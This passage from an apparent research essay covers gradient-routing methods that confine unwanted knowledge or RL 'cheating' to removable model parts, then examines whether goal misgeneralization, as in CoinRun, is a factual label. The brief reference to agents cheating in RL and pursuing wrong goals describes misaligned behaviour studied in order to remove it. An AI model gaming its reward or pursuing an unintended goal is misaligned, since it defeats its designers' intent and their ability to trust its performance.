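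Their remedy resembles dropout. Each text activates only some of the reserved neurons, so the rest of the network can't rely on any of them. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, switch off the removable part of a language model on some of the data that part isn't meant to learn from. They used this to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, which reduced training efficiency by about 6%. In tests on smaller models, less of the unwanted knowledge leaked into the remaining weights as model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the same principle to language models made up of many specialised subnetworks. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, use it to confine cheating to a removable part, and also train the remaining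 part by itself.

In all four methods, the part that is kept gets some training without the part that is removed. Training an agent's value head on encoded real states is similar, because the head learns without the dynamics model's predictions. But none of these studies separates a world model from a value function, and sorting the training examples wouldn't be enough to do it. The vacuum cleaner's record of a single move shows both where the move led and how much dust it collected, so both modules have to be trained on it. A designer would instead have to control which module each loss updates, which an ordinary stop-gradient already does.

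### Does "wrong goal" describe a fact?

When an agent fails in new conditions, an engineer may blame its goals rather than its capabilities. A sceptic can reply that there is no fact about which was at fault. The CoinRun agent acts as if it wanted to go right, but it also acts as if it wanted the coin and believed that the coin was further right. Having separate modules doesn't necessarily settle the question, because part of an error may come from the interaction between them rather than from either one.

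A defender of the label can answer that it makes sense once we specify an intervention. "The dynamics model is at fault" would then mean that replacing the model's predictions with the truth, and changing nothing else, improves a particular measure of performance. That claim is either true or false for a given agent and test.

In CoinRun, the sceptic is right that nothing found in the agent distinguishes a wrong goal from a wrong belief about the coin. It has no world model in which to look for the belief. But Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without referring to beliefs or modules. They ask whether the agent's path $\tau$ is more probable for something that pursues a goal or for a "device" that follows an arbitrary rule:

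$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ ranges over possible reward functions and $d$ over possible rules, and $\eta$ is the prior probability of each. If the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and $p_{\text{agent}}$ is larger on average, the agent has the wrong goal.

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on paths they constructed in a simple maze. When the path led efficiently to the goal's old position, the probability that the agent was goal-directed was 0.9999. When the path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The definition therefore separates clear cases, but the answer depends on which goals the engineer lists. They acknowledge that useful probabilities for goals are hard to specify and that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible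 in complex environments.

An engineer also can't tell what to repair from a label based on behaviour. The corridor robot's reward predictions were correct, and the error was in its dynamics model. But it would count as having the wrong goal, because it kept heading efficiently for the devalued end point.

The perception systems show how precisely an intervention has to be stated. In the car detection system, perfect disparities would greatly improve the result, but a disparity model with a lower average error made it worse. Whether the disparity model is to blame therefore depends on which replacement is meant. In the captioning program, the reranker can be blamed for the largest share of bad captions across 1,000 pictures, but it may not be to blame for a particular caption. In the driving example, the claim that the dynamics model was the main problem held up when Wang and colleagues compared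 the alternative repairs.

The sceptic's objection therefore holds for labels that don't specify the intervention. Once an engineer specifies what replaces the faulty part, whether the other parts retrain and how to measure success, each of these cases has a definite answer, though not always a single part to blame. For instance, the pedestrian detector scored 27.64 with the new disparity model. Training the detector only on nearby pedestrians raised the score to 34.20, and using perfect disparities raised it to 55.19. Either the detector or the disparity model can be blamed, but an engineer without perfect disparities could make only the first repair.
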